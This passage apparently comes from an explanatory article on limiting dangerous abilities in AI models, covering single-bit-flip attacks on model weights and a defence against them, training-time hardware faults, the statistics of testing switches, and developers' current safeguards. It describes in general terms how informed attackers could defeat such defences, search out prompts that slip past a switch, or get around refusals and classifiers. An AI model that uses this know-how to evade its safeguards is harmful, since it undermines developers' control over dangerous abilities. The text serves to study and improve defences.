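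With the defence, no failures occurred in 1,000 random trials. An attacker who knew how it worked would have to change thousands of bits to reproduce the effect of particular single-bit failures. The defence slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% on the hardware tested. It removes the network's dependence on single stored numbers but doesn't make the network redundant, because the large activation is still present as a direction, and removing that direction should do as much damage as before.

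Models vary widely in their vulnerability to single-bit flips. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped suspected weak bits one at a time in three language models. One method selected 64 bits in Llama-2-7B, and 61 of the flips raised the model's perplexity above 1,000. The same method found no such bit in Gemma-2-2B, although another method found three. Many of the flips that damaged a language model also damaged vision-language models built from it when made at the same positions. A weak point in a published model can therefore also be a weak point in products based on it.

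Hardware faults during training follow a similar pattern. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) found in 7,664 training runs that models tolerated infrequent faults, but faults in critical parts of a chip could make training fail completely.

A developer who builds a bottleneck adds another such weak point, and anyone who can trigger it can take the service down. The bottleneck's small size makes it easier to protect, because the developer can store a spare copy of its few critical weights and check them often. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) likewise recommends targeted protection once developers know which components are vulnerable.

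### What testing can establish

Suppose a developer tests a switch on *n* randomly chosen inputs and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a switch works in all 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. A switch that fails on one input in 100 would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, and it would then fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. For the 1,000 random trials with Liu and Chen's defence, the limit is 0.3%. A developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a switch fails less than once in a million uses.

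The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If 300 test questions are really 30 questions in ten wordings each, the upper limit could be as high as 9.5%. Tests of retraining also tend to have few trials, because each trial is a whole training run. If three such runs all fail to restore an ability, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is 63%.

This calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. If only one prompt in ten million gets past a switch, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may search for it systematically and then use it every time. Liu and Chen's defence had no random failures, yet informed attackers could still defeat it with more effort. Adversarial tests can show that particular attacks failed with a particular amount of data and computation, but a new method can overturn that result, as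 the rewritten weights did for the filtered model.

### What developers use now

Developers currently limit dangerous abilities mainly by training models to refuse, screening requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and restricting who can use which model. Anthropic uses some classifiers to block harmful exchanges in real time and more powerful ones to look for jailbreaks afterwards. It exempts some users from the blocking. When it discovers new jailbreaks, it can generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them.

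Refusals and classifiers leave the restricted knowledge in the model. Roland and colleagues point out that attackers can get around them and that developers have to retune them for every release. Restricting access by account is also crude, since each user gets either the full model or a weaker one. With removable modules, a developer could give a vetted laboratory access to a model's advanced virology ability without also giving it every other restricted ability.

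This use remains a research proposal. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. It had not tested the method at the scale of its most capable models or in the full process it uses to train them.
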